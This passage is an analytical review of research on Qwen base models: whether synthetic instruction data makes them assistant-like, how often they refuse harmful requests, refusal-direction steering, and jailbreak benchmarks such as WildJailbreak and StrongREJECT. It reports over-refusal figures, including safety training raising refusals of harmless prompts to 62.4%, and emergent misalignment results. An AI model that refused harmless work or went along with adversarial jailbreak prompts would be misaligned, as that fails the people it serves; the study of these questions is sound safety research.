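In the same comments, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, argued that the Qwen models had not simply learned to predict the internet. He quoted the Qwen2 report's sentences on synthetic text and instruction data and wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the same were true of Qwen1.5, the generation Kissane and colleagues had tested.

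Another participant asked for evidence that Qwen2 had trained on synthetic data from Qwen1.5. Yang and colleagues state in the report that Qwen models generated pretraining text, and the participant accepted this as "clear evidence". The statement shows some of the data was synthetic, but Yang and colleagues don't say that Qwen1.5 generated it.

The participant also argued that a model is still "trained to predict the next word on the internet" even if developers filter the corpus or add instruction data near the end. The participant didn't seem to think it mattered whether the data mixture was the same early and late in training. Chan replied that he had never disputed the next-word objective, only the words "on the internet", because the developers had used synthetic data and private instruction examples.

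Each side conceded something. Chan had argued in a longer comment that the instruction data had "a huge effect" on Qwen2 and explained why it tends to refuse. In support, he wrote that the Qwen2 base models reliably follow two different conversation formats and do about as well on benchmarks as the instruct versions. He later withdrew that comment because LLaMA 1 also refuses, but he kept the weaker claim that filtered or synthetic pretraining data, together with ChatGPT's output on the web, is plausibly a large part of why newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently.

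Kissane and colleagues added a limitation to the post, acknowledging that they knew little about how Qwen1.5 and Google's Gemma 2 were pretrained. They had learned only after publishing, from Chan's comment, that such pretraining data might be filtered or partly synthetic. They said this could blur the usual distinction between "base" and "chat" models.

Chan may have conceded more than he needed to. LLaMA 1's refusals show that a base model can refuse without being trained on Qwen's data, but that data could still account for most of Qwen's refusals, or for their more fluent style.

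The argument about "the internet" affects which models make a good baseline. If the refusals come from public web text, other companies that crawl the same web should get similar ones, but if they come from Qwen's private data, they result from one developer's choices and another company's base model may not have them.

### Unaligned for practical purposes

Many safety researchers assume that refusal comes from post-training. Kissane and colleagues quote Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction in chat models that controls refusal and described refusal as "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". The usual reason given is that pretraining trains models to predict the next token.

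Qwen describes the Qwen2 base models as "unaligned to human preferences", which supports this usage. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also supports it, defining base models as generating text "without additional optimization for following instructions or for safety". This definition rules out only "additional" optimization, so a model pretrained on a corpus full of instruction data still meets it, provided that no separate training stage follows.

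Safety researchers often need to know whether a checkpoint needs safety training, and it can need that even if it sometimes refuses. *SAFER* (2025) describes a method that has a model reason about safety before it answers, and applies it to both Qwen2-7B and its instruct version. One test was SciSafeEval, a specialised safety benchmark that measures the attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful requests that succeed. After ordinary SFT, the model that started from the base checkpoint scored 95.0%, so whatever Qwen2's pretraining taught about refusing gave little protection on this test. After the full method, it scored 34.2%.

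However, Qwen's own instruct model scored 99.2% on the same benchmark before any further training. So if a high rate of harmful answers makes a model unaligned, the instruct model is unaligned too.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence that the base checkpoint is a distinct starting point. They wanted to give models new beliefs or habits by training them on synthetic documents, but training the instruct model on the documents directly damaged the model. So they trained small weight changes on what they call the "pre-trained checkpoint", such as Qwen3-14B-Base, and added those changes to the instruct model.

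One measure of damage was how decisively a model preferred one of two items, scored from 0 to 100. The unmodified Qwen3-14B scored 65.3. Direct training lowered this to 33.4, while changes learned on the base checkpoint lowered it to 44.5. In OLMo 3, a model with public checkpoints from several stages, only changes learned before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoided this drop. If a base checkpoint were already equivalent to a fine-tuned assistant, learning the changes there should not have had this advantage.

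The advantage was smaller for Qwen than for Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen's base checkpoint avoided about a third of the loss, while Llama's avoided about three quarters. We would expect this if Qwen's base model were already closer to an assistant. But the models also differ in size, training data and post-training, and Nutter and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also infer from the base checkpoint that emergent misalignment "does not depend on post-training". In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training the instruct model directly on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 15.0% of the time. Changes learned on the base checkpoint produced them 0.13% of the time at normal strength, and 15.8% when the researchers multiplied the changes by three.

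This shows that the harmful change can be learned before post-training, although the model that gave the bad answers still contained all of Qwen's post-training. Qwen3's pretraining text included instructions and question-answering, and the base checkpoint may have learned about assistants from them. The result therefore does not show that the effect can arise without assistant-like training data.

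### How much of the dispute is verbal

Three compatible descriptions could apply to a Qwen2.5 base checkpoint that answers bare mathematics questions, has had no declared post-training and rarely refuses. Liu and colleagues could call it "SFT-like" because of how it behaves. Kissane and colleagues could call it a base model because it learned by predicting text before any chat fine-tuning. A safety researcher could call it unaligned because nobody has declared any safety training.

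The post agrees with its critics that some base models don't behave as if they were unaligned. It also claims that Qwen1.5's base and chat versions refuse through the same internal direction, so the base model is unaligned in the procedural sense but not in the behavioural or internal sense. The disagreement with Chan was mostly about the cause.

People who use Qwen as an unaligned baseline also start from the procedural sense of "unaligned", and by Qwen's own account they are right, since it declares no post-training for the base models. They go wrong when they infer from this that the model has no assistant-like behaviour, or that everything an instruct model does differently began in post-training. Arditi and colleagues make this kind of claim with the word "exclusively", and evidence can contradict it.

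### Three questions of fact

Liu and colleagues' evidence on whether Qwen's base checkpoints act as assistants covers mathematics, where Qwen's declared question-answer data is most plentiful. A general claim also needs tests on ordinary requests, with and without a template, and a comparison with base models from other developers. If Qwen's checkpoints answered no more readily than models with little or no instruction data, the case for calling them partly instruction-tuned would be much weaker.

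**Does the base model refuse by the same mechanism as the instruct model?** A base model that seldom refuses may still contain that mechanism, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to what post-training added. It could also refuse for a different reason, as LLaMA 1 may do when it replies that it doesn't understand. Refusal counts can't distinguish these cases, so experiments on the refusal direction are needed.

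**Is Qwen's own data the cause?** Other possible causes include ChatGPT transcripts on the web, human text in which people decline requests, and filters that removed harmful examples. The cleanest experiment would be to pretrain the same model with and without Qwen's instruction and synthetic data. Only Alibaba has the corpus for that, so outsiders must rely on older models, other developers' models and smaller experiments of their own.

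## Do Qwen base models answer like assistants?

Qwen2.5 base models answer mathematics questions much as an assistant would, even when nothing in the prompt suggests a conversation. There is less evidence for other subjects, and some of it suggests that the models don't answer like assistants there. Most of the evidence on mathematics comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave base models the same questions in different layouts.

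### One question in three layouts

They gave six base models 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three of the models came from Qwen: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The others were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the math-focused DeepSeek-Math-7B, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters.

One layout was the question alone. Another was the R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It starts with a plain English description of a conversation between a User and an Assistant who thinks before answering, with tags around the thinking and the answer. The question follows, and the prompt ends at the start of the Assistant's turn. A third layout, the Qwen-Math template, marks the turns with Qwen's control tokens, and its system message is an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in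 a box.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort the responses into answers and mere continuations. They told it to count any attempt as an answer, "regardless of how complete or accurate the answer is". They then looked for the layout in which each model answered most often.

The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without it. The Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered 100% of the time.

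With the R1 template, even the "nearly pure" DeepSeek-V3-Base writes like an assistant. One of its responses begins, "To solve this problem, let's start by defining the variables". Qwen2.5 is therefore not unusual in writing like an assistant, but it is unusual in doing so without a template.

A base model can respond like an assistant and still get the answer wrong. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints a response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a question about four dice rolls. The question asks for the probability that the running total equals 3 at some point, as a fraction m/n, and then for m + n. The model sets out a numbered plan, writes a program, finds fault with it, tries again and gives 325 as its boxed answer. The correct answer is 265. A judge who counts attempts would still give this response full marks.

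### What the layout does to the score

Liu and colleagues then tested the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks. They added a fourth layout, which puts four worked examples before the question. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and layout | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, four examples | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
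| 1.5B, R1 template | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.5B, Qwen-Math template | 20.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B, bare question | 16.7 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| 7B, four examples | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 |
| 7B, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7B, Qwen-Math template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 7B, bare question | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

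The paper gives the 7B model's AIME score on bare questions as 0.2, but this must be a misprint for 20.0, because with 0.2 the row would average 34.2 instead of 38.2.

Both base models score highest with the bare question, except that the smaller one scores 3.3 points higher on AIME with the Qwen-Math template, a difference of one question out of 30. With the bare question, both models' averages are within seven points of those of their instruct versions, which are 39.8 and 45.1.

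The 7B model's result with the R1 template is hard to attribute to a lack of ability, since the same weights solve 69% of MATH500 without the template. Liu and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5B model in each of the three original layouts, and every version reached about 40% when trained on a suitable set of questions. With the Qwen-Math template, the best training set consisted of grade-school problems, which were much easier than the tests. These problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics, so it probably had most of the skill already.

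It is also odd that the bare question beats a prompt with four worked examples, by 68% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. Examples normally help a base model by showing it that an answer should come next and what the answer should look like. These models evidently didn't need examples to respond with a solution. The examples may even have done harm, by leading the models to imitate a style of solution that suited them less than their own.

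### From the scores to the training data

The inference about Qwen's pretraining starts from how a base model treats a bare question. It continues with whatever usually followed such questions in its corpus, so roughly

P(answer | question) ≈ a / (a + b),

where a is the number of similar passages in which an answer follows, and b is the number in which something else does, such as the next question on an exam paper. If a is 99 times as large as b, the model answers about 99% of the time. The Qwen2.5 models always answered, so b was probably very small in their mathematical data.

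Putting the question inside a template lowered the scores, which suggests that questions in the corpus seldom appeared inside such templates. This result and the declared question-answer pairs led Liu and colleagues to hypothesize that each question and its answer were joined as plain text.

Each step leaves room for other explanations. Textbooks and homework forums, in which people's solutions follow the questions, would have the same effect on the answering rate as chatbot output, so the rate doesn't show who wrote the answers. DeepSeek-Math-7B also specialises in mathematics but answered more often with a template than without one, so a lot of mathematical text is apparently not enough to produce Qwen's pattern. But the two models' corpora surely differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the synthetic pairs are the cause.

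The low scores with templates are weaker evidence. The R1 template asks for the answer between tags, and a model would get no credit for a correct answer placed where the scoring program didn't check. The Qwen-Math template contains control tokens, which could lower the scores of a base model that had rarely seen them in training, however its question-answer data was formatted. Contamination could also raise scores on the bare question relative to the templates, because a model that had memorised a benchmark problem and its solution would recall the solution best from the problem's exact wording.

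Liu and colleagues came close to testing the hypothesis directly. They took a Llama-3.2-3B base model with extra pretraining on mathematical text and trained it for two more epochs on questions and answers joined as plain text. Its average on the five benchmarks fell from 6.0 to 0.14. The template may explain this drop, which resembles what happens to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 template. The team probably used that template here too, since it used it for the reinforcement learning that followed. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 20.7, compared with 14.8 for the version without the joined pairs and 6.8 for the original Llama.

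So training on joined pairs can reduce a model's score to almost nothing and still leave it with skills that reinforcement learning brings out. The experiment lacks a score on bare questions. If that score had jumped while the score with the template collapsed, the Llama model would have reproduced Qwen's whole pattern, and the hypothesis would be much better supported.

The phrases models use to correct themselves are another small clue. Liu and colleagues counted these phrases in 40,000 responses from each model. The Qwen2.5 family favoured "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data explains the difference. That is plausible, but the phrases could come from many sources besides question-answer pairs.

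### Other subjects

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B answered bare mathematics questions as readily as the specialised models, so the behaviour isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. But Qwen2.5-7B's corpus included the Qwen2.5-Math data, and every question in the test was mathematical. The model could have learned to answer mathematics problems without learning to respond to other requests, such as requests for advice.

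Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that Qwen2.5 base models have "native instruction-following capabilities". They came to it through a training method called EMPO, which uses questions without knowing the right answers. EMPO samples several responses to a question, groups them by the meaning of their final answers, and gives each response the reward

r = |c| / G,

where |c| is the number of responses in its group and G is the number sampled. If 8 of 12 responses agree, each of the eight gets 0.67, and a response that agrees with no other gets 0.08. Training then makes the more popular answers more likely.

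This works only if the model gives fairly consistent answers from the start. The Qwen2.5 base models did, but the Llama 3 base models were so inconsistent that training failed to converge, and Zhang and colleagues used Llama instruct models instead. They hypothesise that the difference comes from the synthetic question-answer pairs in Qwen's pretraining.

They give no benchmark scores for the Llama base models, so the contrast comes from failed training runs, not from measuring instruction following. A difference in mathematical skill could also explain it. A model that can solve a problem tends to reach the same answer each time, while one that can't may reach a different wrong answer on every attempt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-3.2-3B averaged 3.3% before reinforcement learning.

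Zhang and colleagues also cite MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, as evidence. They asked the Qwen2.5 base models to reason step by step and put the letter of the answer in a box, and they write that the models did so and scored well above chance. Their table, which again gives percentages, also covers GPQA, a harder science test with four options per question.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: base, no examples | MMLU-Pro: base, five examples | MMLU-Pro: instruct | GPQA: base, no examples | GPQA: base, five examples | GPQA: instruct |
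|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 55.2 | 15.9 | 23.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 62.9 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 42.9 |

The claim fits the 7B and 14B models on MMLU-Pro but not the 3B model, which scored 6.8%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, both the 3B and 7B models scored below chance when given no examples.

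A score below chance suggests that the model often gave no usable letter at all. Suppose that the letters it did give were at least as accurate as guesses. Then

share of questions with a usable letter ≤ score / chance.

For the 7B model on GPQA, this comes to 15.9 / 25, or at most 64% of questions. For the 3B model, it is at most 45%. Some answers may be missing because the responses ran too long, but an assistant that follows instructions shouldn't lose a third of its answers this way.

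Five examples in the prompt raised every score in this table, whereas four examples hurt the Qwen2.5-Math models. The 3B model's MMLU-Pro score rose fivefold. Evidently it could already answer many of the questions but didn't use the requested format until the prompt included examples, as one would expect of a base model. The examples also demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, so the gain isn't only due to format.

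EMPO raised the 3B model's MMLU-Pro score to 34.1%, about as much as five examples did, without supplying any correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model select reasoning it had already learned in pretraining. For the smaller models, part of the improvement may simply have come from finishing with an answer more often.

### The unverified IFEval scores

IFEval would be a more direct test. It checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and it requires little knowledge. A participant in djstrong's discussion claimed that Qwen base models score about 40 and that a base model should score near 15 or lower, but the claim is unverified and the participant gave no figures for individual models.

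Even if the figures are accurate, they need careful interpretation, because a model that ignores its instructions will still satisfy some of them by accident. For example, a long, rambling answer will meet a minimum length. A model that follows no instructions could therefore score 15, and one that scored 40 would still have failed most of the test. A useful comparison would test base models of similar size with the same prompt layout. If Qwen still led, that would be the best evidence so far that its base models follow instructions outside mathematics.

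djstrong, who runs leaderboards for Polish, also wrote that Qwen base models usually do better there than the instruct versions. This doesn't show that they act as assistants. Many benchmarks reward a short or multiple-choice answer after a few examples, which suits a base model well, and post-training can lower such scores.

### Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

Tests on newer checkpoints are scarce. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes one on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, run as part of a study of the words models use when asked introspective questions. Given the questions in the chat template, the base model produced gibberish. The researchers concluded that it could not interpret the control tokens and that the chat format is "a post-training artefact".

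They then replaced the template with a plain sentence asking the model to answer the following question, and sampled 50 responses per prompt. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's responses and 35% of the instruct model's, and "understanding" in 16% and 34%. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the instruct model's responses but in less than 9% of the base model's, which the researchers treat as noise. They read this as a sign that post-training amplified a vocabulary the base model already partly had.

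These figures measure word choice, not how often the base model answered the question. The researchers also note that the two models received different templates, so the gap combines the effects of post-training and the template. They suggest giving the base model worked examples in a matching format, which they had not done.

Despite these limits, the gibberish suggests that base checkpoints from the same developer can differ sharply in how they handle the chat template, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved half of MATH500 in a layout with the same kind of control tokens. A token that rarely appears in pretraining gets little training, and a small model might treat it much like noise. If the team wrote Qwen3's declared instruction data as plain text, that data could still have taught the 1.7B model to answer requests, but testing only with the chat template would not reveal this.

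There seems to be no public test of this kind for Qwen3.5. Qwen says it trained the control tokens, so the gibberish is less likely to recur, at least for the 9-billion-parameter model. However, a model that can process the template may still not respond to it as an assistant would, and Qwen does not recommend the checkpoint for direct interaction.

### How little other base models need

Even if all of these results are right, Qwen's data may not be special, because any capable base model may be very close to answering like an assistant. An, Kim and Kim (2024) make the strongest case for this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They suggest that models learn during pretraining how requests and responses go together, for example from question threads on Stack Exchange.

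To test the idea, they changed SFT so that it couldn't teach this connection. Ordinary SFT shows the model a request q and trains it on the response o. Their method, response tuning, deletes the request. The two objectives are

SFT: maximise log p(o | q)

response tuning: maximise log p(o).

The second way trains a model on an assistant's responses without the requests they answer. If the model can then answer new requests, it must have learned to interpret requests before this training.

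An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma 2 models and Mistral-7B on responses without the requests (response tuning), using three public datasets, the smallest of which has 1,000 examples. People then rated the models' answers to 805 varied instructions and accepted about 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B and 84% from Gemma-2-2B. Raters also compared Llama trained on 52,000 responses with a version trained on the requests as well (ordinary SFT). They called 80% of the pairs a tie and preferred ordinary SFT in 16% and response tuning in 4%, so the requests helped a little, mostly with choosing a suitable format.

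Training also worked with text that was not originally written as an assistant's responses. In another experiment, the team trained Llama on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had cleaned up, made easier to read and adjusted in tone. The model could then respond appropriately to a range of instructions, in the concise style of a news report. Prompting also worked without changing the weights. A prompt with a few sample responses and no requests worked about as well as one with both requests and responses.

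The developers of these models don't publish their pretraining data, so the models may also have seen assistant transcripts. An and colleagues therefore repeated the test on OLMo-7B, and the result held. OLMo-7B's pretraining data is public and, according to its developers, contains no text in the chat format used for the experiment. This rules out familiarity with that format as the explanation, but the model could still have learned from questions and answers on the web.

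These experiments included no Qwen models, so their results serve as a comparison. If Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo need only a little help to answer requests, it is not unusual for a Qwen base model to answer after a few examples or a short fine-tuning run. The same reasoning applies to the gains from five examples on MMLU-Pro, and would apply to most demonstrations that a Qwen base model "can chat".

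It does not explain why Qwen2.5 answers mathematics questions without a template. In the study by An and colleagues, raters rejected 95% of Llama's responses and 94% of Gemma-2-9B's before any tuning. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 100% answering rate that Liu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5, because the raters also rejected responses that repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated text, while Liu and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted any attempt. But Liu and colleagues used the same judge for all six of their models, and without a template the Llama and DeepSeek models still answered less often than Qwen2.5.

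The ability to respond to requests therefore seems common among base models, and Qwen2.5 differs in how readily it uses that ability on mathematics problems. The 805 instructions could test whether it responds as readily when asked to plan a trip or write a letter. An untuned Qwen2.5-7B would count as an assistant in this broader sense only if raters, under the same rules, accepted much more than the roughly 5% of responses they accepted from Llama.

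## Do Qwen base models refuse, and how harmful is their text?

Some Qwen base models refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests. Few other tests cover Qwen's base checkpoints. The best-known, from 2024, used a model with only half a billion parameters, and some of the others don't measure refusals.

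A model that refuses to write insults on request may still continue a paragraph that already contains them. There is almost no published evidence on how Qwen's base checkpoints behave when given such a paragraph.

### The 2024 test

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues tested three base models (Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat version of each on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set for testing how easily people can misuse a model. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

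The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

It is easy to mistake the 48% for Qwen's own rate, but it is a mean over three models from three developers. The text of the post doesn't state Qwen's rate separately. It does put LLaMA 1 at about half. If that means 50%, the rates of the other two add up to

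3 × 48 − 50 = 94.

Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma 2 9B might both have refused about 47% of the requests, or Qwen might have refused 30% and Gemma 64%.

Kissane and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Each request therefore has one fixed response, and the refusal rate can differ from what a user would see with random sampling. Suppose a refusal has probability 0.4 for some request, and the other 0.6 is spread over many openings, none above 0.2. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, while sampling would produce one 40% of the time. If a single helpful opening had probability 0.5 instead, greedy decoding would never produce a refusal.

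Kissane and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact rates, because small edits to the prompt can greatly change a base model's output. They later credited Qi and colleagues with an earlier finding that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B refuse. For Qwen, they found that one small checkpoint refused some harmful requests, often in words close to a chat model's. Qwen has since released base checkpoints in four more generations, trained on far more text, so we can't assume the 2024 result applies to them.

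### How far the prompt moves the rate

The prompt format differed across the three base models. Qwen1.5-0.5B received Qwen's full chat template and handled it without trouble. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the Gemma chat template, so the researchers added colons and replaced the label "model" with "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they used the layout of its chat version, Vicuna, but left out the opening description of a polite AI assistant to keep the base model from "cheating" by learning its role from the prompt.

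The researchers therefore tested Qwen in the layout most likely to bring out assistant-like behavior. That is a reasonable way to find out whether the model can refuse at all, but a poor way to estimate how often it would refuse a request without a template, which matters more to someone who uses the checkpoint that way. Even Gemma's small edit may have had an effect, since the word "assistant" hints at who is speaking.

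Adding Vicuna's description of an assistant raised Pythia 12B's refusal rate from 13% to 100%. That 87-point increase is about twice the average gap of 42 points between base and chat models in the main test. Anyone who compared Pythia with the description to another base model without it would learn very little about the two sets of weights.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that a shorter hint, a cue of a few tokens added to the prompt, could also make Olmo-3-7B-Base refuse a harmless request or stop it from refusing a harmful one. The harmless request was about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. Without a cue, the model answered it in all eight sampled responses.

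A base checkpoint therefore has no single refusal rate. The rate can change with the requests, the layout or the scoring rule.

### What phrase matching misses

Scoring by opening phrases takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses refusals with unusual wording. For example, a response that begins "Phishing is a crime, and nobody should do this" contains none of the phrases listed above. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, and that the size of the undercount depends on each model's style. It uses another language model as the judge instead.

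This kind of error can distort a comparison between base and chat models, because post-training tends to make refusals uniform, while a base model can decline in many ways. Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals for this reason and read through responses as a check. Suppose a base model refused 60 of 100 requests and the phrase list caught 80% of those refusals, while its chat version refused 92 and the list caught 98%. The measured rates would be 48% and 90%, a gap of 42 points, when the true gap was 32.

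Phrase matching can also count too many refusals, because a response may open with "I'm sorry, but this is dangerous" and then give the instructions anyway. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on teaching safety before post-training, counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and doesn't deliver the harmful information, so a disclaimer followed by harmful content counts as an answer.

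"Incompetent refusals", such as claims not to understand the request, are harder to classify. Kissane and colleagues noticed them in LLaMA 1, whose ordinary refusals were also short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. General incompetence would not explain why LLaMA 1 declined mostly harmful requests. It refused about half of those. The three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about 10% of them, even if the other two refused none.

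Base models can also produce incoherent text, which neither refuses nor helps. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports that Falcon3-7B-Base doesn't refuse and that 73% of the model's output is unsafe, but describes much of this unsafe output as "degenerate continuation rather than compliance". Neither a low refusal rate nor a high unsafe rate therefore shows that a base model gives usable help.

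### Newer Qwen checkpoints

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* has the clearest result for a recent Qwen base model. The paper is mainly about attacks on chat models, but it also reports how three base models and their instruct versions responded when directly given 200 requests from the GuidedBench benchmark. The numbers are the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Base checkpoint | Instruct model | Difference in points |
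|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 96 | 48.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5 | 85.5 | 56 |

Qwen3.5-9B's base checkpoint refused 195 of the 200 requests, more than the instruct versions of Llama and Ministral did. On this test, it doesn't fit the usual description of a base model as one that doesn't decline harmful requests.

The other two base models show that recent base models commonly refuse requests, but not usually as often as Qwen. Some of Qwen's higher refusal rate could come from the prompt format. If each model received the requests in its own chat template, the comparison would favor Qwen, because this checkpoint's training included the template's control tokens. The refusals would still reflect the model's weights, but they wouldn't establish how it responds to a request without the template.

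The high refusal rate also makes it less likely that the contradictory training label on this checkpoint's model card is a copying error, but it doesn't prove that the checkpoint had safety training. Refusals in the pretraining text could also have caused the high rate.

The 2024 and 2026 results are not enough to conclude that Qwen's base models refuse more with each generation, because the same model's refusal rate can differ between tests. The Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 47.5% of the GuidedBench requests, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports a rate of 21% on 100 AdvBench requests, where responses were scored by their opening phrases. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the requests, the prompt or the scoring. Comparing models within one test is safer, although a template can still suit one model better than another.

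### Harmful answers from Qwen3

For Qwen3, there is a test of harmful answers, which is related to refusal but not the same. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three models in several ways to study how each method changes refusal. They also tested the models before this training. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the responses to two sets of harmful prompts:

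- StrongREJECT: 420 prompts in seven forms. One form is the plain request, and the other six disguise the request or add pressure to comply.
- WildJailbreak: 2,000 adversarial prompts, written to get around a model's refusals.

They also used 250 prompts from XSTest that are harmless but look dangerous, like the question about the Python process, and counted refusals to these by matching phrases. The table gives percentages for the models before fine-tuning.

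| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 | 59.1 | 0.4 |

On StrongREJECT, about a third of Qwen3-8B's responses were harmful, about half as many as Llama's. The rest were not necessarily all refusals, because harmless evasions and garbled replies also count as safe. But the XSTest result suggests that many of them were. Qwen refused 43 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 15 for Llama and 1 for Gemma, and a model that only produced safe-looking nonsense wouldn't be expected to decline harmless prompts in recognisable phrases.

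Qwen's safety advantage over Llama shrinks to only about four points on WildJailbreak, which uses more elaborate prompts than StrongREJECT.

Safety training also still reduced harmful answers considerably. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples, 4,000 of them about safety, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 33.3% to 7.4%. The same training raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 17.2% to 62.4%, so part of the gain came with much more indiscriminate refusing.

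The Qwen results may not come from a base checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues write that they fine-tuned all three models "fully from base models", and they label the versions without fine-tuning "base". But they call the Qwen model "Qwen3-8B", which is Qwen's name for the assistant. They most likely mean Qwen3-8B-Base. If they did start from the assistant, the comparison with the Llama and Gemma base models would be unfair, and the first row would not be evidence about Qwen's pretraining.

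The evidence on Qwen2 is weaker still. *MLLMEraser* (2025), a paper on making models forget information, includes one example in which what it calls the Qwen2-VL-7B base model, which takes images as well as text, refuses to write a false product review that would mislead customers. The example shows that the model can refuse, but not how often it does. The *SAFER* result for Qwen2 doesn't show how often the base model refuses either, because it was measured after further fine-tuning. There doesn't seem to be a published refusal rate for the base language models of Qwen2 or Qwen2.5.

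### Adding the refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to test whether base and chat models produce refusals in the same way.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a model's activations consisted of only two numbers, and that these were the values for two harmful and two harmless requests:

- harmful: (4, 3) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 4)
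- harmless: (1, 3) and (3, 5), with mean (2, 4).

The refusal direction is then

r = (5, 4) − (2, 4) = (3, 0).

The second number varies from request to request, but its average is the same in both groups, so the second entry of r is 0. Only the first number separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding r to the first harmless request gives (1, 3) + (3, 0) = (4, 3), which matches one of the harmful requests. If the rest of the model turns a high first number into a refusal, it will now refuse this harmless request. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

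Kissane and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the base models' activations, at the layer it came from:

h′ = h + c·r,

where h is the activation and c is a number that the researchers could adjust. With the direction added, the Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests. They also began to refuse harmless ones. Directions from the base model and from the chat model both worked, and the resulting refusals differed only slightly in wording.

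This result shows that a base model can refuse when its activations are changed in this way, but not that its ordinary refusals arise in the same way. The opposite test gave stronger evidence. Suppressing the direction greatly reduced refusals in the Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 base models, but not in LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training in Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 mostly strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

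LLaMA 1 fits this account less well. Adding a refusal direction made it refuse more often, so the model had some way of turning signs of harm into a refusal. But a direction computed from the base model often led to incompetent refusals, while Vicuna's direction led to refusals more like a chat model's. Kissane and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that LLaMA 1 has more than one way of refusing or that it is too weak a model for the method to give clean results.

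### From the base model to the instruct model

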